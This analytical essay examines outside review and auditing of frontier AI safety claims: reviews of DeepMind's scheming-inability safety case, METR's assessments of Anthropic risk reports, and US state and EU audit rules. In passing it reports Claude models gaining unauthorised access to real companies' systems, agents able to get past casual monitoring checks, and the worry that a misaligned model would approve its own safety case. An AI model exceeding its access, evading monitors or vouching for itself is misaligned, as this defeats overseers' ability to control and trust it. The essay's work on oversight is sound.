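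The last of these complements Froome's argument that a good process doesn't guarantee a safe product. The first is partly unfair, because Barrett and colleagues complain that there is no "proof" that the model wasn't underperforming, and SCSC tells reviewers not to seek unattainable proof of this kind. Asking for better evidence would have been reasonable.

### What the structured review added

An appendix to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* allows a rough comparison between reading a safety case and reviewing it systematically. Six people each spent about one day a week on the project for three months, a total of about four person-months. At the start, each read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts.

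The team's pooled notes from that first reading already contained many of the problems that the later work would develop, and everyone could see that the case was incomplete. How many problems each person spotted immediately depended on their experience with AI, AI testing and safety assurance. This fits the earlier evidence that reviewers find different flaws and that domain expertise helps.

The team then spent about six weeks on a structured review. They worked through the argument claim by claim, read the cited research, searched for counter-examples, drew up an 11-component model of the whole system, and traced ways the system might cause harm. This made vague doubts specific enough for Google DeepMind to answer. For example, a reader might vaguely suspect that stealth might not be necessary, but the developer can respond more easily to a concrete case like the CrowdStrike example.

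When the team looked back at its first notes, it also found four significant points that the structured work had not developed. One was that the safety case treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be partly capable of it. Another was that it seemed unclear whether the paper argued that the model was incapable or that people could control it. A method with many steps can direct attention away from a doubt that fits none of them, so it seems worth rereading the first notes before the review ends.

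The comparison is weak evidence for the method. The team had spent the week before the first reading studying Assurance 2.0, the approach it was about to apply, so that reading wasn't naive. Barrett and colleagues didn't count how many problems each stage found, and no second team spent four person-months reviewing the same case another way. They credit the structured method with bringing out important concerns, but one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-created it. Six capable people might have found just as much by reading carefully and arguing with one another.

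Google DeepMind had already acknowledged many of the defeaters on the reviewers' list (at least nine), including that the human results it compared with the model's were few and noisy. The reviewers objected that the company had named these defeaters without measuring the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

The safety case may have been only a research exercise, but Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standards for a decision to deploy a system. They couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. The company cited the case in its published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its safety policy called its approach to misalignment exploratory. If the paper was meant to start a discussion, a missing hazard log is hardly a failing. The review is still a good guide to what a safety case would need before anyone relied on it.

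### What access adds

The reviewers spent some of the four person-months reconstructing things that Google DeepMind may already have had. They clarified the intended top-level claim with the company before they started, and let it comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with it. They say that with closer contact they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information. METR, by contrast, was able to ask Anthropic questions in a shared chat channel.

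Access also let METR find factual errors. Barrett and colleagues could see that Google DeepMind had defined a term badly, but not whether someone had miscounted survey answers. But anyone can check nearly every step of their review against published sources, while parts of METR's reviews depend on documents that the company under review supplied and outsiders can't see.

Preparing material for outside reviewers can itself reveal problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for such incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with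 METR in August, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident in it. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

With enough access, a reviewer can also test a safeguard instead of reading about it. METR lists a March 2026 exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The Opus 4.6 report relied partly on such safeguards. Three weeks of one person's time is much less than Barrett's team spent on a single paper, but that person needed a company willing to give an outsider access.

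Reviewing a safety argument takes a mixture of skills that few people have. Barrett's team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, although some members had never worked on a safety case. The team recommends that a review team's most experienced member lead the review, and that newcomers practise on a small safety case that others have already reviewed. METR hasn't published how many hours its reviews took, but it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for all of its work.

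### When the reviewer writes the assessment

A reviewer of somebody else's argument starts from that person's list of dangers and choice of evidence. METR avoided this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, by making its own assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without the company's permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

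METR examined whether agents had the means to cause harm, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. The companies let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning, and see non-public information. METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement. That is a far larger group than Anthropic's 16, although METR asked about different things.

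Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR might publish, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised METR on structuring and negotiating the arrangement, which suggests that access on these terms took some work to secure.

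According to a machine-written summary, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR's judgement was roughly that agents could get past casual checks but not an active investigation. A company's own risk report might have reached the same view, but because METR chose the questions, its review could still bring up a danger that a company had left out of its own argument. Covering four companies also makes it easier to notice when one lacks a safeguard the others have.

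METR still depended on the companies to give it access and the relevant information. A reviewer's own assessment also needs to be reviewed by someone else, because METR can become attached to its list of dangers just as a developer can. The people best placed to correct it may be the developers, who have an interest in the result.

### Reviews from the autumn of 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report raises the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company's estimate of the risk from automated research stays at "low", but it is less confident in that estimate because the models now score too high on the best tests for the results to be informative.

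Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of its misalignment section by Claude. Any error Claude points out could be useful because people can check it, but Claude's approval would be worth much less. A misaligned model would have good reason to approve an argument that it was safe, and an aligned model might approve it too, so approval does little to show whether the model is aligned.

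Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the full report but had not done so when the report came out, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two sections that autumn, with very different access for each.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can test the reasoning, but it couldn't have uncovered something like the wrong answer about training in 2025.

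In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could now redact confidential information from the review, and METR could say publicly whether it had done so and whether the redactions affected the findings. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models available on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters more than most of the earlier ones, because a company sets such a threshold to know when its precautions need to change.

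METR also made its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The two statements don't contradict each other, because they cover different months and measure different things. They show that METR was right in May to object that Anthropic had considered only full automation.

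Outsiders will find this estimate hard to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes review by other experts more important. In 2025 the redactions had been small, and METR had thought that publishing the missing details would add little. By late 2026 METR had much better access, but readers had to take more of its findings on trust.

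## Who could audit frontier AI safety claims, and under what rules?

METR could review Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic agreed to it, and the two organisations negotiated what METR could see and publish. Governments have begun to write rules for outside reviews, but most of these rules only require developers to disclose whether they used outside reviewers. Illinois is the only American state that will require an independent audit. The auditors will mainly check whether a developer followed its own published policy, which is easier than judging whether the developer's safety argument is sound.

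### California and New York require disclosure

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Lawfare. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

SB 53, the law that followed, mostly relies on trusting developers rather than verifying their claims. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, disclose their risk assessments and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state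 may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but agree that California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

New York took a similar path. Its RAISE Act would originally have made large developers hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must describe in detail how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to use any.

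New York requires developers to send a new state office summaries of any assessments of the risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Large developers share the cost of running the office, and none can pick a friendlier one, which makes the arrangement a little like the central pool that paid auditors in Gujarat. But a summary is a poor basis for judging an argument. A summary of Anthropic's staff survey, for instance, might have left out the flawed answer options.

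The act also defines the harm in question, which Google DeepMind's safety case did not. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law would not cover a developer that reached the same capabilities with less computing power.

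### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit from 1 January 2028. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). That month, DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only American AI law with a third-party audit requirement.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Like the British rule on fees for independent safety assessors, these rules still leave the auditor with an incentive to win next year's contract.

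The act requires the auditor to show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired a few such people might qualify. The act doesn't mention skill in judging arguments.

The law's strongest provisions are those on access. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes, which would make it harder to compare a long argument with its evidence.

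The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's main section, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. That section requires the developer to have and follow a framework covering ten topics, such as how the developer sets risk thresholds, but doesn't set the thresholds itself. The job is therefore closer to an audit than to an assessment in Froome's sense, and such an auditor could approve the infusion pump's free-flow tests without asking whether an alarm stops the drug.

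The same section also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could widen the auditor's job. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section might have to assess whether "the risk is very low" is a misleading summary of the evidence, and that comes close to judging the argument. But the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer can reasonably believe a bad argument. We won't know how broadly auditors will apply this clause until the first audits.

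Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy that names the people involved in the audit and describes its method. The developer makes the redactions but must describe and justify them as far as it safely can.

### Voluntary verifiers

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813, which requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical experts and are independent of the companies they assess. The organisations may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over a conflict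 of interest or a misleading audit report.

These organisations could judge a safety argument directly, since the law defines them by their skill at assessing risk. But no developer has to hire one, and the law gives the organisations no right of access. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit requirement begins, so the first Illinois auditors are unlikely to have a California designation with any track record.

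Other legislatures are exploring the same idea. Fathom (2026), which promotes the idea, reports that Virginia has ordered a study and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot. In Congress, a bipartisan draft bill would have the federal government license such organisations. The bill would require large developers to be audited twice a year and bar states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

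### Testing the model instead of the argument

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its chapter on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires developers who sign to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the Code or the developer can't find a suitably qualified evaluator.

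The judgement that two models are similarly safe is based partly on comparable benchmark scores, but two models could easily have the same scores and differ in how often they cheat or hide what they are doing. American regulators relied on a similar comparison when they certified the 737 MAX as a modification of an earlier aircraft, and they missed a critical difference between the two. The second exception gives a developer less reason to search hard for an evaluator, because failing to find one excuses it from the test.

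An evaluator who tests a model examines one part of the evidence, and someone still has to review the developer's argument from that evidence. The tests may also mislead. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

The European Commission can also act as a reviewer. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand information, access models and order recalls.

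In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims a licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that it amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing who the government's reviewers are, what qualifies them, or whether they read the developer's safety argument as well as test the model.

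| Rule | Must outsiders review? | Who chooses the reviewer? | What does the reviewer judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the two agree |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the two agree |
| Illinois act | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | Mainly compliance with the act and the developer's own framework |
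| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it uses one | Risk, compliance or both |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The developer | How the model performs in tests |
| US voluntary framework | No | The government | The model before release, and possibly more |

### What developers' own promises are worth

Without a legal duty, outside review depends on what developers promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and 46 co-authors, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that only a few developers accounted for most outside assessments. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and the contracts were usually confidential. Some developers didn't name the evaluators they had used. Other arrangements were more ambitious. OpenAI had outsiders review its safety work on an open model, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each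 other's systems. A competitor's staff know how such systems fail, but they have reasons to be harsh, or to be lenient if they expect leniency in return.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the full August 2026 risk report, but that discretionary power is much weaker than a rule requiring a review at a certain capability level or date.

From 2027, New York's law will penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework, by up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If the framework promises an outside review before every major release, skipping one could lead to a penalty. But because the law sets no minimum for such reviews, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise them only "where appropriate".

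### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want something much stronger than any of these rules. In their definition of frontier AI auditing, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how its managers make safety decisions.

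They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers, and count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples.
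- **Level 2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the findings.

A Level 1 auditor can catch what looks like an honest mistake, such as Anthropic's wrong answer about training in 2025, but has little protection against a company that gives a wrong answer on purpose and sticks to it.

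The access terms go well beyond documents. Depending on the level, auditors might examine a model's internals, its training records, the company's allocation of computing power, and its governance records, and they might interview staff. Only some of the team might read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarise material too sensitive to share at all, but someone would then have to check that system.

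To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so a company can't shop for a favourable auditor. People moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors would observe a cooling-off period. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria rather than only checking the company's. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to the company paying for its own audit, but they don't make any of these alternatives a condition of an audit.

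The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test some models before release, and a few of these tests have given government testers unusually deep access. Brundage and colleagues would still leave most audits to private organisations, because they doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts or adapt quickly enough. Governments would instead set minimum standards and supervise the auditors, perhaps through an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The FAA's oversight of Boeing illustrates the staffing problem, but it also raises doubts about the proposed solution, because supervising private checkers takes expert staff too.

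Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations could gain business if companies adopted the paper's proposal. Under the proposal, auditors should disclose this kind of conflict of interest, though it doesn't make the paper's argument wrong.

### Reviews may take longer than the models last

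A review takes weeks or months, and a developer may change the model before the reviewer finishes. METR's March 2026 review took four weeks, which would barely have fitted into the 30 days that the American framework allows. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

They propose reviewing different things on different schedules. A company's governance changes slowly, so a thorough periodic audit can cover it. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a narrower review, and automated monitoring would watch for changes in between. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when any of those conditions was no longer met. For example, if the finding about the pump's bolus timer had been limited to software version 2.1, it would have lapsed when the manufacturer installed version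 2.3.

This works only if the auditor learns about the change. It also doesn't help when a new model differs from its predecessor in a way that undermines the main argument, such as a new ability to recognise tests. In that case the developer has to delay the release or go ahead without a review. Under Illinois's law the developer can release the model without a review, because the audit is yearly and isn't a condition of release.

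### A weak audit could be worse than none

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

A favourable audit should reassure people only to the extent that the auditor is able to find problems. Suppose that 30 of every 100 safety arguments have a serious flaw, and that auditors never fail a sound one. If they catch half of the flawed arguments, they pass 85, of which 15 (18%) are flawed. If they catch only three, they pass 97, of which 27 (28%) are flawed. The weaker audit reduces the risk of relying on a flawed argument only from 30% to 28%, which is harmless in itself but dangerous if the public trusts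 both audits equally.

A weak audit could also help a company in court. Under SB 813, an audit that meets a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a case about harm from AI.

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues make the same comparison more cautiously. Auditors failed to prevent the scandals at Enron and Wirecard, and financial auditing still suffers from an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while auditors see their task as more limited.

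Assurance levels are meant to close that gap by showing how strong an audit was. They would probably help regulators and insurers, who have reason to learn the difference between Level 1 and Level 2, but a newspaper reader may notice only that the company passed. The levels also describe how much an auditor saw and how much it took on trust, not how many flaws it would find. For example, QinetiQ could have requested every document in the Nimrod safety case without reading them.

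### How many reviewers would it take?

The objection that too few qualified people work outside the companies depends partly on how many there are. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as a new class of professionals that policymakers increasingly turn to, but nobody appears to have counted how many could review a whole safety argument.

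Demand is easier to estimate. The number of full-time reviewers needed is

developers × releases per year × teams per release × person-months per review ÷ months each reviewer can work on reviews in a year.

The table covers the seven companies whose safety policies Brundage and colleagues compared: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Barrett's team spent about four person-months on a single safety case. The table assumes that a full-time reviewer can spend eight months a year on reviews and the rest on training, holidays and negotiating access. It includes a second team because any one group of reviewers will miss some flaws. The last column is based on a guess that a review with full access to the company takes four times as long as Barrett's.

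| Releases per developer per year | Releases in total | One team, 4 person-months | Two teams, 4 person-months each | Two teams, 16 person-months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 reviewers | 7 reviewers | 28 reviewers |
| 4 | 28 | 14 reviewers | 28 reviewers | 112 reviewers |
| 12 | 84 | 42 reviewers | 84 reviewers | 336 reviewers |

The answer is proportional to the number of releases, so it depends heavily on what counts as a release. New York and Illinois require a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, and the Illinois act leaves developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A company that updates its models every month could therefore have anywhere from one to 12 releases a year.

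If 30 suitable people were available, they could do 60 reviews a year at four person-months each. That is enough for one team to review eight releases from every developer, or for two teams to review four. If each team needed 16 person-months, two teams could review only one release per developer. At the lowest estimate of four person-months per audit, Illinois's yearly audit of all seven companies would need about four people, and the twice-yearly audits in the federal draft would need seven. These audits are easier to staff because they don't examine every new argument.

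Average workload also understates how many reviewers are needed in busy months. To finish a four-person-month review in 30 days, a team needs at least four full-time people, assuming they can divide the work neatly. If three companies release models in the same month and each release gets two teams, that takes 24 people at once, even if they have little to do the next month.

The estimate of four person-months could be too high, since an experienced team with better access to the company might work faster than Barrett's did. It could also be too low, since Barrett's team reviewed one paper about one danger, and a full risk report covers several.

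Supporters of outside review say there are more potential reviewers than it seems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that "thousands of individuals" are willing to help evaluate risks, far more than any company's own team, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. A large pool is useful for some tasks, such as trying to make a model misbehave, but willingness doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a test for hidden goals supports the claim that a model has none.

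Not every member of an audit team needs every skill, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. Suppose only five independent people in the world could judge a certain kind of evidence, and each review needed half a month of one person's time. If each worked eight months a year, together they could contribute to 80 reviews a year, nearly enough for monthly releases by all seven companies. Rare specialists are less of a bottleneck if generalists do the rest of the work and recognise when they need a specialist.

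Money is probably not the main obstacle. Assuming each reviewer costs $400,000 a year, 112 reviewers would cost about $45 million a year, less than the commitments METR raised in six months in 2026.

Independence may be harder to secure, because the field is small and people move around it. Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel helped lead the drafting of the EU Code and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Such moves aren't improper, and reviewers who have worked inside a laboratory know things that outsiders don't, so any cooling-off period temporarily excludes some of the most knowledgeable people. If ten of the 30 suitable reviewers had recently left one of the seven companies, regulators would have to choose between a strict rule that left them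 with 20 reviewers and a looser one that allowed closer ties than they would like.
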